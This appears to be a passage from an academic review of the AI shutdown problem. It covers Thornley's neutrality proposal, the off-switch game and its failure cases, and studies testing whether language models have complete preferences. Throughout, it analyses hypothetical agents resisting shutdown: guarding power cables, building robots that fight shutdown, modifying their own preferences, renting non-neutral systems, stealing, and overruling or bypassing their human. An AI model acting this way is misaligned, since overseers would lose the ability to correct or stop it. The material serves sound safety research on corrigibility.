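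Developers have to train for only one of these conditions, POST. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy Negative Dominance, Acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness and the condition against costly shifts by default, although he thinks training for POST could also instil the extension to lotteries directly. Maximality extends his definition of preference to choices among more than two options. Resisting Shutdown is Costly depends on the situation as well as the agent, and developers can make it true more often by making resistance more costly.

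### Useful agents and Neutrality+

An agent that accepts shutdown is of little use if it can't plan. Suppose a POST agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can take $1 now, or invest and get $3 at the second step if it is still running, which is 99% likely. Taking the dollar is better if the agent runs for one step ($1 versus nothing), and investing is better if it runs for two ($3 versus $1). Neither action is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality does not determine which one the agent chooses.

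Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. He assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. Each length i then has its own utility function uᵢ. If X and Y make the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

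Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length.

The sum makes sense only if the utility functions share a scale. Thornley sets the scale with a method borrowed from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The method compares two gambles, each with even chances. One gives either a one-step life with $1 or a two-step life with nothing. The other gives either a one-step life with nothing or a two-step life with $1 at the second step. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, the extra dollar is worth the same at both lengths. Developers would train this indifference by rewarding the agent for choosing randomly between the two gambles and for reliably choosing any slightly improved version of either. The agent must be indifferent because a preferential gap would not fix a scale.

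The rest of the proof uses transitivity and a weak form of independence: mixing a third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, preserves indifference between them if they give every length the same probability. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy both. In the investment case, it goes as follows:

1. Investing gives 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers this to an even gamble between a short life worth 0 and a long life worth 2.5.
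2. By the shared scale and weak independence, it is indifferent between that gamble and one in which 1.2 units move from the long life to the short one, giving 1.2 and 1.3.
3. By Neutrality, it prefers this gamble to taking the dollar, which gives 1 and 1.
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

A neutral+ agent thus acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it cannot change how long it will live. It can act this way while having accurate beliefs about its own power. Thornley compares it to a person who thinks their chance of dying at each moment is fixed. Such a person would still save for the future but see no point in precautions against death. Designers can choose which fixed probabilities the agent acts on. If an extra dollar in a short life counts as much as 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as if the short life were half as likely as the long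 one.

However, the agent ignores all news about these probabilities, including news that has nothing to do with its own power. If shutdown after the first step became 99% likely, investing would bring the user 3 cents on average, while the other action would bring $1. The agent would still invest unless its designers had set the scale differently in advance. Thornley criticizes earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman because their agents act as if shutdown will never come, and so invest even when they will very likely be shut down before the investment pays. Neutral+ agents can make the same mistake if the probability of shutdown changes after their designers set the scale.

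An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks all same-length lotteries, and a competent agent faces no other kind in deployment, so its preferences are complete over every choice it meets there. Money pumps for incomplete preferences therefore rarely apply, because a trader cannot offer the agent two options that it leaves unranked. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where it chooses between trajectories of definite, different lengths, and they later affect what it ignores. But having complete preferences over the available options doesn't make the agent an expected-utility maximizer.

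### Accidents and power cuts

Suppose the paperclip maker builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Neutrality does not rule this out, because the agent spent all its resources on paperclips and no alternative does better for any given trajectory length. Thornley calls this accidental resistance. The agent would leave the button alone if it were elsewhere, so he recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, because it is unlikely to block them all by chance. That works if the methods are independent, but one large project that happened to cut off the engineers' access to a site could disable every switch there.

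A related difficulty comes from how Thornley defines shutdown. He doesn't want a neutral robot to walk into traffic, so he suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Suppose a robot that collects rubbish knows that the signal will come at the fifth step. Crossing a busy road gives it an even chance of earning 4 or 0, and waiting for a gap gives it 3. Its life is counted up to the signal, so both options have the same length even if a car destroys the robot first. It therefore compares an expected 2 with 3 and waits.

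The same definition would let the robot use resources to avoid people who stop it some other way. If an engineer pulls out the power cable without sending the signal, the robot is incapacitated, as it would be by the car, and guarding the cable is compatible with Neutrality. The definition therefore has to count every shutdown method people may need as the signal, and the agent has to learn to do the same.

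### Survival as evidence of power

A neutral agent compares actions conditional on each length of life, and surviving longer can be evidence about what the agent is able to do. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks that if it resists shutdown and survives to the second step, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips there. Resisting still gives 0 paperclips in a one-step life, against 1 for allowing shutdown, but it gives 10 in a two-step life, against 3. Each action is better at one length, so Neutrality no longer determines the choice. If paperclips are valued on the same scale at both lengths, Neutrality+ favours resisting, which totals 10 across the two lengths, over allowing shutdown, which totals 4.

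Thornley, who credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting such cases, expects them to cause little trouble. An agent that allows shutdown and survives also gets good news, since it learns that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. He thinks this news will usually matter more, because agents will be less sure about people than about their own power. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. Suppose a feeble attempt gives 11 paperclips in a two-step life and still 0 in a one-step life. Neutrality then requires the agent to prefer the feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%.

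He adds that the evidence matters less as the agent learns about itself, while resistance always uses resources. People can also make resistance less attractive by training in some aversion to it or by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist. Thornley says that even a weak aversion makes his cost condition true more often, but it would not help in this example, because allowing shutdown is better at both lengths only if the aversion is worth more than 7 paperclips in a two-step life. The reply about feeble attempts does more to limit the danger.

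### New agents

A neutral agent might build other agents because they are useful, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley concedes in an online comment that POST alone does not rule this out. If making new agents helps at every possible trajectory length, a POST agent will make them.

He replies that an AI system can make new agents most easily by copying itself, and that exact copies will also be neutral. To make capable agents that are not neutral, it would have to train them, and it would then face its own alignment problem. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every form of resistance, and the agent would not spend resources to hide it if secrecy only gave it a longer life. This reply underestimates the risk that an agent with a budget rents a system that another company built without POST and sets it to making paperclips. The agent would not have to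 train anything, and the rented system might resist shutdown for its own reasons.

### Plans made before the news

Some neutral agents would commit in advance to resisting shutdown later, a behaviour Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". In an example Thornley adapted from theirs, a money-making agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss at the first step decides what comes next. If the coin lands heads, the agent will live for a third step and earn nothing there. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80% chance of stopping after the second step and a 20% chance of earning $3 at the third. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will fight off shutdown if the coin lands tails, which raises the chance of reaching the third step in that case from 20% to 80%.

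In a two-step life, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. In a three-step life without the robot, the coin probably landed heads, and the agent earns $2.50 on average. With the robot, a three-step life is more likely to mean the coin landed tails, and the average rises to $3.33. The robot costs nothing, so a neutral agent builds it.

If the agent can't bind itself like this, it will not resist. Once the coin has landed tails, resisting doesn't raise the $3 the agent would earn in a long life, and resisting costs something at both lengths. Thornley therefore thinks the danger comes from commitments, which also have costs. If the robot costs $1, the agent earns $1 instead of $2 in a two-step life and $2.33 instead of $2.50 in a three-step life, so it doesn't build the robot. With equal scales, though, a neutral+ agent would still build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents.

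Thornley also expects cheap commitments to be easy to spot. Suppose the agent can build its robot secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents, and building it openly makes immediate shutdown 99% likely. Neutrality requires the agent to prefer the open method, because that method does better at every length and the extra risk of shutdown does not count. If the cheapest method is secret, he thinks the agent will probably commit to shutting itself down at once unless it gets the very best news, since that gets it close to the highest average at each remaining length. This is fairly safe, as he says, but an agent that shuts itself down whenever it gets disappointing news would do its job poorly.

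### Neutral agents violate independence

The robot case is an instance of something more general. Thornley uses three lotteries to show that neutral agents violate independence.

| Lottery | Chance of a one-step life | Total in that case | Chance of a two-step life | Total in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | $1 | 0.2 | $6 |
| Y | 0.2 | $1 | 0.8 | $5 |
| Z | 0 | none | 1 | $1 |

The agent prefers X to Y because they tie in a one-step life and X is better in a two-step life. When each is mixed equally with Z, the one-step results still tie at $1. But most of the two-step lives in the mixture of X and Z come from Z, and they average about $1.83. The mixture of Y and Z has many more two-step lives worth $5, so its two-step average is about $2.78. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, although independence requires it to prefer the mixture with X.

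Giving up completeness is therefore not enough for this solution to the shutdown problem. An agent that has preference gaps but satisfies the independence axiom, like the career chooser, cannot be neutral in cases like this one.

The violation makes the agent exploitable if it decides one step at a time. Suppose it holds a ticket for X or Z on a coin toss, and its utility at each length is the number of dollars. It will pay 10 cents to replace X with Y on the ticket. If the coin then gives it Y, it will pay another 10 cents to swap Y for X. It ends up with X or Z, as it would have for free, but has lost up to 20 cents. Gustafsson's pump for independence assumes complete preferences, and a neutral+ agent has them in deployment, so it is open to this kind of pump even though it escapes the pumps for incompleteness.

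Y is what the agent gets by paying $1 to resist shutdown, and X is what it gets by allowing shutdown. With foresight, the agent would refuse the first trade, but it would pay to make sure that it kept Y. This gives it a reason to change itself. An agent has no reason to protect a gap in its preferences and no strong reason to fill one, but a neutral agent before the coin toss wants its later self to prefer Y to X. A modified agent that preferred Y would resist shutdown.

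Resolute choice would have the same effect as modification. A neutral agent that stuck to Y after the toss would be acting against its preference for X, and it would resist shutdown without needing any robot. Thornley relies on resolute choice to explain why agents can keep their incomplete preferences, but avoiding the money pumps for incompleteness never requires an agent to act against a present preference. Designers would therefore need an agent that uses its past choices to break ties but doesn't carry out plans it no longer prefers.

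Thornley answers the worry about self-modification in the same way as the one about robots. Changing its own preferences is likely to be difficult and resource-intensive for an agent, and developers can make it more so. A neutral agent will choose the method that takes the fewest resources, which will probably be visible. It can also hardly do better than to modify itself to shut down on all but the best news. These predictions about the resources required don't follow from the theorem, and they are weakest for a system that can easily edit its own instructions or memory.

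### Recklessness

An agent that ignores the probability of shutdown does so even when its own behaviour would cause the shutdown. In Thornley's example, a neutral agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99% chance of carrying on to a second step and earning another $100. If it steals, the chance is 1%, because people will probably catch it and shut it down. The agent steals because stealing earns $1 more than working in both a short life ($2 against $1) and a long one ($102 against $101), although the user's expected gain is $3 from stealing and $100 from working.

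Thornley replies that every approach short of full alignment will produce some choices that people dislike. He adds that the agent lets people shut it down after a bad choice, so they avoid the worse outcome and can then retrain it. If it learns to care about breaking the law, so that stealing is worth 0 at the first step instead of 2, then working is better at both lengths and the agent works. A common worry in AI safety is that developers must get a powerful system's goals right on the first attempt, because a misaligned system won't allow a second. Thornley argues that the chance to retrain eases this worry, since with POST only the lack of preference about length has to be right the first time.

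The third reply is good if the agent's first bad choice is a petty theft, but much weaker if that choice is irreversible. Because a neutral agent is reckless, the threat of shutdown also doesn't deter it at all. That threat can deter many capable agents from misconduct, but a neutral agent will behave well only if it already prefers behaving well when it compares lives of the same length. Developers would have to find the harmful cases and train against them, and until they did, the agent might be more dangerous in ordinary matters than a maximizer that wanted to avoid getting caught.

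### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST imposes a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares the POST agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather not have paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent makes the best of whatever length its life has and ignores that it could make its life longer and do more.

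In his example, an agent collects coins in a simple grid. Its life lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. Suppose the short life yields one coin and the long one yields two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets 2 coins. Cullen and colleagues train agents to spread their choices evenly over the possible lengths, and an agent that does so presses the button only half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the long life yields 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long life increases.

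*Towards Shutdownable Agents* scores agents on two measures that explain this result. One is how evenly they randomize over lengths, and the other, usefulness, is the share of the available score they achieve given the length they chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected score would better match the ordinary idea of usefulness. They don't use it because agents would have to prefer longer lives to do well on it, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown.

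The grid is a training environment, where the agent knows exactly what the button does. Thornley argues that a competent agent in deployment never faces such a choice and won't choose at random whether to continue a valuable project. So Thorstad's figure for the loss does not carry over to deployment. His objection still applies, because a neutral agent won't give up anything to stay running, however much good it could do, and the theft example shows a larger loss than the grid does. Thornley's answer to the windshield case does not meet this objection, because it shows that the agent acts consistently with its own preferences, while Thorstad's point is that its users would prefer the longer life.

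Thornley can reply that the agent still invests, plans and avoids injury, and that its users can make up for the missing preference by leaving it switched on when they want a project to run longer. That restores most of the lost value when someone is supervising and wants the work to continue, but little when the agent works alone and has to keep its own server running, or when its users don't know what they would gain by waiting.

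Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what an agent without POST would do. If it would stop when clearly asked, as Thorstad thinks it might, developers would accept the loss for protection they don't need. But Thornley designed the proposal for the case in which alignment has already failed. In that case, the agent would have spent the longer life it gives up on goals its developers don't want, such as making paperclips.

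## When an uncertain agent defers to a human

Thornley's neutral agents let people shut them down because they won't give anything up to change how long they run. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley found another reason for an AI to accept shutdown, and theirs relies on expected utility. They imagine an AI that wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. The user may know that the AI is about to make a mistake, so the AI does better by leaving the off switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the two approaches are independent, because a neutral agent could be certain of its objective.

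### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that can do something on a person's behalf. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its payoff is whatever the person gets. It moves first and has three choices:

- Act at once, for instance by disabling the off switch, which pays U.
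- Switch itself off, which pays 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which pays U, or switches the robot off, which pays 0.

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting pays max(U, 0). The proof that the robot should wait is short:

1. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
2. So the average of max(U, 0) is at least E[U] and at least 0.
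3. So E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). The right-hand side is what the robot gets from the better of acting and switching off.

If the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, the inequality is strict and waiting is the only best choice.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action when it would bring 10 and stops it otherwise. The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident that the action is good, but it doesn't disappear. If the probability of +10 is 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

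The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If a random event such as a lightning strike determined whether the robot was switched off, waiting would average the results of acting and switching off, so it could never beat the better of the two. A robot that already knew U would learn nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error would be a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

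An uncertain robot can tolerate some human error. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, so waiting remains the best choice until e reaches about 43%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) works out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics.

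### Why free information helps an expected-utility maximizer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of that theorem in 1967. Here, the information is the person's answer, from which the robot learns whether U is positive.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and one full of white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on the draw wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. An agent that doesn't know which urn was selected expects 1 from the bet. An agent that finds out before deciding bets only if the black urn was selected, so it expects 1.5 before finding out. Learning first never lowers the expected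 payoff, because the agent can choose the best option for each urn instead of one option for both.

The same argument can be stated with the axioms. Let f be the act the agent would choose without the information.

1. After any piece of news, f is still available. By completeness and transitivity, some option is at least as good as all the others, so the agent picks something at least as good as f given that news.
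2. By independence, replacing one part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the whole gamble worse. Replacing f with the agent's choice after each piece of news therefore gives a plan at least as good as f.

The argument doesn't use continuity. An agent that ranks one value infinitely far above another also never loses by accepting free information.

Good's theorem also depends on assumptions that do not concern preferences. Learning must not change the agent's options or how much it values the outcomes. The agent's choices must not affect which state of the world is actual. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization, so that its ranking after learning something is its current ranking conditional on what it learns.

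London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for agents that are unsure of their own values. An agent can refine an act by distinguishing two ways of carrying it out. If its present valuation of the act equals the valuation it expects to have afterwards, and it thinks the two ways may differ in value, it gains on average by refining the act before choosing. For an agent with two values that it won't trade off against each other, they prove only that refinement has some chance of revealing an option that is best on both. The career chooser might discover a kind of musical career that scores (6,5), which beats a law career's (1,5).

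### How free information can do harm

In another example from Bradley and Steele, the two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Before it learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the same bet is worth 1. Once it learns the urn, whichever urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

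Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin, which means it always chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. After learning the urn, it declines the bet, because the bet could be worth −1 and declining is worth 0. Without the information, it would take the bet and expect 1. If it foresees this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning the urn. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that when the original probability is close to 0 or 1, ignoring information of this kind does much better than using it.

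Gamma-maximin gives every option a single number, its worst expected value, so the agent's preferences are complete, but they violate independence. An agent with preferential gaps instead has no preference between betting and declining once it learns the urn. It may bet whichever urn it is and lose nothing by having learned, or it may decline in both cases and end up with 0 instead of 1. Bradley and Steele prove that a permissive rule much like Maximality allows the agent to pay to avoid free information but never requires it to, which is partly why they favour such rules. The agent can also avoid the loss by planning. Before it learns the urn, it prefers always betting to never betting. If it remembers this and doesn't decline in both cases, it can accept the information safely. As with the money pumps for incomplete preferences, it never has to act against a present preference.

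### When the answer may be wrong

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) argues that AI agents might refuse information for several reasons. Many people are averse to risk or to unknown probabilities, and designers might want AI to share that caution. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes, can require an agent to avoid information because the evidence might mislead it. Even an expected-utility maximizer can refuse information. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and an agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly will face some decisions in which turning information down maximizes expected utility.

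The original game's result still holds if the person's answer takes effect directly. Waiting then yields max(U, 0) for every value of U, so it is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the robot's attitude to risk. The robot needs only a dominance principle to reach this conclusion. Neth acknowledges that aversion to information matters when the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself.

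His other argument does apply when the answer takes effect directly. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answers are perfect, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. If her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. The robot in the first example could tolerate an error rate of 43% because it was much less sure that the action was good. At any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough in an action will take it without asking.

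Rob still satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem. At an error rate of 2%, hearing Alice's answer without being bound by it is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. Rob won't defer because that means giving up the option to overrule her, and Good's theorem assumes that the agent keeps all its options. Even if Alice never errs, Rob will book without asking if the delay lowers the payoff by more than half a unit.

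Milli and colleagues, whose result *The Veto Variable* cites, found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its inferences about their preferences can do better than one that obeys. Neth replies that even if Alice is probably mistaken, it is good for Rob to overrule her only if his initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Suppose a robot is wrongly confident that people would accept a permanently orange sky as a side effect of stopping climate change. People need this robot to ask them first, but it won't ask because it is confident. Thorstad's suggestion that an AI would treat a shutdown request as evidence of danger has the same problem, since an AI that trusts its own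 judgement enough will discount the request.

### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that deference can fail even if the person is perfectly rational and both players maximize the expected value of the same utility function. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code or modern code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

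| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The payoff is 0 if the code isn't run. If the AI always waits for the person's decision, she switches the AI off on version 1.0, where she expects −1 from running the code, and lets it run on version 2.0, where she expects 2. The average payoff is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best joint policy therefore has the AI bypass the person whenever it has legacy code, even though she never makes a mistake with the information she has.

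If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could run it in the two good cases and stop it in the two bad ones, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one player can communicate everything it observes, the other can make every decision. They also prove that an AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's. But giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, unless the change leaves one of them knowing everything the other knows.

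### Serving a person who can't rank everything

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) assigns the incomplete preferences to the person the robot serves. She sends the robot a sample of her choices, from which it infers a probability distribution over her utility function. The robot then compares a new option with the status quo, and can implement the new option, do nothing or defer to her.

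For a person with one utility function, Benavoli and colleagues recover the results they first proved in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). If she is rational, the robot never does better by avoiding her supervision. If she sometimes errs, deferring can be best only if the robot is uncertain about her utilities. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

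They then consider how developers collect data on human preferences. People typically have to say which of two answers is better and can't call them incomparable. Suppose the career chooser has to answer this way and does so by weighting her two scales. If the weight on the first scale averages 0.6, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the clarinet at (5,1) over the law at (1,5) about 84% of the time. She always picks the better-paid legal career over the ordinary one. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the 16% of answers in which she picks the law over the clarinet as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will not defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to report that they can't compare two options, and that robots should represent them with several utility functions.

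This is a good reason to change how developers collect the data. But the theorem meant to restore deference is false as stated. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better by all her utility functions. They claim that if she is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is never dominated. Suppose the robot thinks the new option would change her two utilities by either (10,−1) or (−1,10), with equal probability. She would keep the status quo in both cases because one utility would fall, so deferring always gives (0,0). Acting gives (4.5,4.5) on average, so it dominates deferring.

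The proof assumes that deferring gives the human the better of the two options on each scale separately. That would average (5,5), but she cannot get that result from any choice. The theorem also fails for the normally distributed beliefs in the paper's model. If the gains on the two scales are independent and normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, acting is worth 2 on each scale and deferring about 1.96.

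In both Hare's tickets and Lederman's consumer example, a gamble is attractive on average even though the agent prefers none of its possible results to the alternative. A robot could avoid the problem by preferring one option to another only if the first gives a better result in at least one state of the world. This robot would never prefer acting without asking, because doing so never gives a result that the person prefers to what she would have chosen. Bales and his co-authors accept a principle of this kind, but a robot that follows it must give up the independence axiom.

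### Commands that outrank tasks

Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem without relying on incomplete preferences. In their model, a human commands a robot to stay on or shut down, and each of the robot's options combines a task with one of those two outcomes. The robot must never block a shutdown the human has commanded or cause one she hasn't. Its preferences about tasks and about shutdown must also be independent of each other, so its utility is the value of the task plus a value for staying on or shutting down. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can meet these requirements only if the second value depends on the command, which in effect gives the robot a bonus for obeying.

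The bonus for obedience must exceed any possible difference in task value. If each task is worth up to 4, a bonus of 10 is enough for two tasks, but three tasks worth 12 could lead the robot to block a shutdown. With an infinite bonus, every obedient option would have the same infinite value, so the robot couldn't choose between tasks. The proposed alternative is a lexicographic utility, which compares options by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. These preferences are non-Archimedean, since no amount of task value can make up for disobedience, but they are complete, because the robot can rank any two options. If designers can set a limit on the total value of the tasks, an ordinary utility function with a large enough bonus has the same effect.

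Giving obedience strict priority over tasks causes trouble when the robot is unsure what its actions will do. If every action carries some chance of disobedience, the robot will give up its whole task to lower that chance by one in a million. Benavoli and colleagues recognize a similar problem with a rule against killing, which might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee because driving could kill someone. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe fallback, such as a pilot who takes over when the autopilot shuts down. But a competent agent always has some doubt about whether its actions will succeed, so two actions may rarely have exactly the same chance of obedience. Tasks would then seldom affect its choices. The model also assumes that people may make mistakes about tasks but never about the shutdown command.

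### Whether deference needs completeness

In the original game, waiting is still optimal if the robot has a set of probability functions for U instead of one. Waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off for every value of U, so its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. This result does not require complete preferences, provided that the person has a single utility function and never errs.

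If the person can err, a robot with gaps in its beliefs may be permitted not to defer. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise, and the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Waiting is worth 11p − 2 and acting is worth 30p − 20. At p = 0.6, waiting is better, by 4.6 to −2. At p = 0.98, acting is better, by 9.4 to 8.78. A robot whose probabilities range from 0.6 to 0.98 has no preference between the two, so Maximality permits it to act without waiting for the person. A maximizer with a single p between about 0.18 and 0.947 would have to wait, and one with a lower p would switch itself off.

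The general claim that an uncertain assistant will defer to a rational person requires completeness, because it fails when the person's preferences have gaps and the assistant adopts them. In the example with gains of (10,−1) or (−1,10), the assistant's preferences can satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, yet it strictly prefers to act without asking. When the person can rank every option, the assumptions most likely to fail are that she makes no mistakes and that the assistant has no private information. If either fails, an expected-utility maximizer may stop deferring. A neutral agent accepts shutdown without relying on the person's judgement, so its acceptance doesn't depend on either assumption.

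## Whether trained AI systems have complete preferences

Several conclusions about shutdown and goal preservation hold only for agents with complete preferences, and no theorem shows that training produces such agents. Researchers therefore have to examine the choices trained systems make to find out whether their preferences are complete. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers can easily offer them the same choice many times in different wordings.

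### What a test for gaps needs

Thornley's behavioural definition counts random choice between two options as a lack of preference. Noise and indifference also produce random choice, so a test for incomplete preferences needs a third option that improves on one of the first two. Suppose a model picks X and Y equally often, and picks Y+, an improved version of Y, over Y 99% of the time. If the model is indifferent between X and Y, or has a single utility scale with the same noise in every choice, then Y+ is as far ahead of X as it is of Y, and the model should pick Y+ over X about 99% of the time too. If its preferences between X and Y are incomplete, it may still pick X and Y+ equally often.

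A model can also give consistent answers despite having a preferential gap. If it has to answer "A" or "B", it might settle every such case by the position or wording of the options, just as the career chooser might go by alphabetical order. The tester therefore has to vary the order and phrasing and see which answers change.

### Fitting one utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options and averaged the results. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed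 utility with its own mean and variance and predicts that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher draw.

The fit improved as models got larger. The chance that three randomly sampled outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences. The argument for goal preservation predicts this result, although Mazeika and colleagues add that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

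Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They acknowledge that an agent might have preferential gaps, but they measure completeness by how decisively a model answers, and they found that larger models answered more decisively. This measure would give a low score to an agent that has complete preferences but is exactly indifferent between many outcomes, and a high score to an agent that settles its preferential gaps by a fixed rule.

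They also found that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and they interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. A preferential gap that large improvements can close would produce the same answers. To distinguish indifference from a gap, the researchers would have needed to offer a slightly larger sum, such as $3,100. If GPT-4o still always picked "A", it would have had a gap between the money and the car.

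The fitted model can also treat a gap as noise. Suppose Y has mean utility 0 and Y+ has mean 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, while X has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The model then predicts that the agent will choose Y+ over Y 99% of the time but over X only 54% of the time, much as it would if it had a gap. Testing an improved version of X, called X+, would distinguish noise from a gap. If X is really that noisy, an improvement large enough for the agent to choose X+ over X reliably would also make it choose X+ over Y reliably, whereas an agent with a gap could prefer X+ to X every time and still not rank X+ against Y.

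*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. If a model answered at random on a share g of the pairs and the fit predicted all the others, accuracy would be 1 − g/2, so this result is compatible with preference gaps in about 11% of pairs. The share could be higher if the model settles its gaps by a rule that the utility function can imitate. The study also found a mismatch between the fitted rankings and the models' behaviour in further experiments. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise reports that preferences estimated from choices under uncertainty describe models' later actions much better than their stated preferences do. A good fit to a model's answers to preference questions is therefore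 limited evidence about what it would do as an agent.

### Improving one option step by step

The closest study to a sweetening test is *Incoherent Values?* by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026). They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, had a language model write seven versions of each, from worst to best, and kept 100 of these ladders after checks. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, repeating every question 20 times, ten in each order. If a model's preferences are coherent, its chance of choosing the ladder's outcome over a given statement should never fall as the outcome improves.

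When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared each step with an outside statement, the chance of picking the step rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored highest on this measure, at 80.1%. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-5.4's smallest version from 25.3% to 58.2%. Size mattered less, since GPT-5.4's middle version scored higher than its largest.

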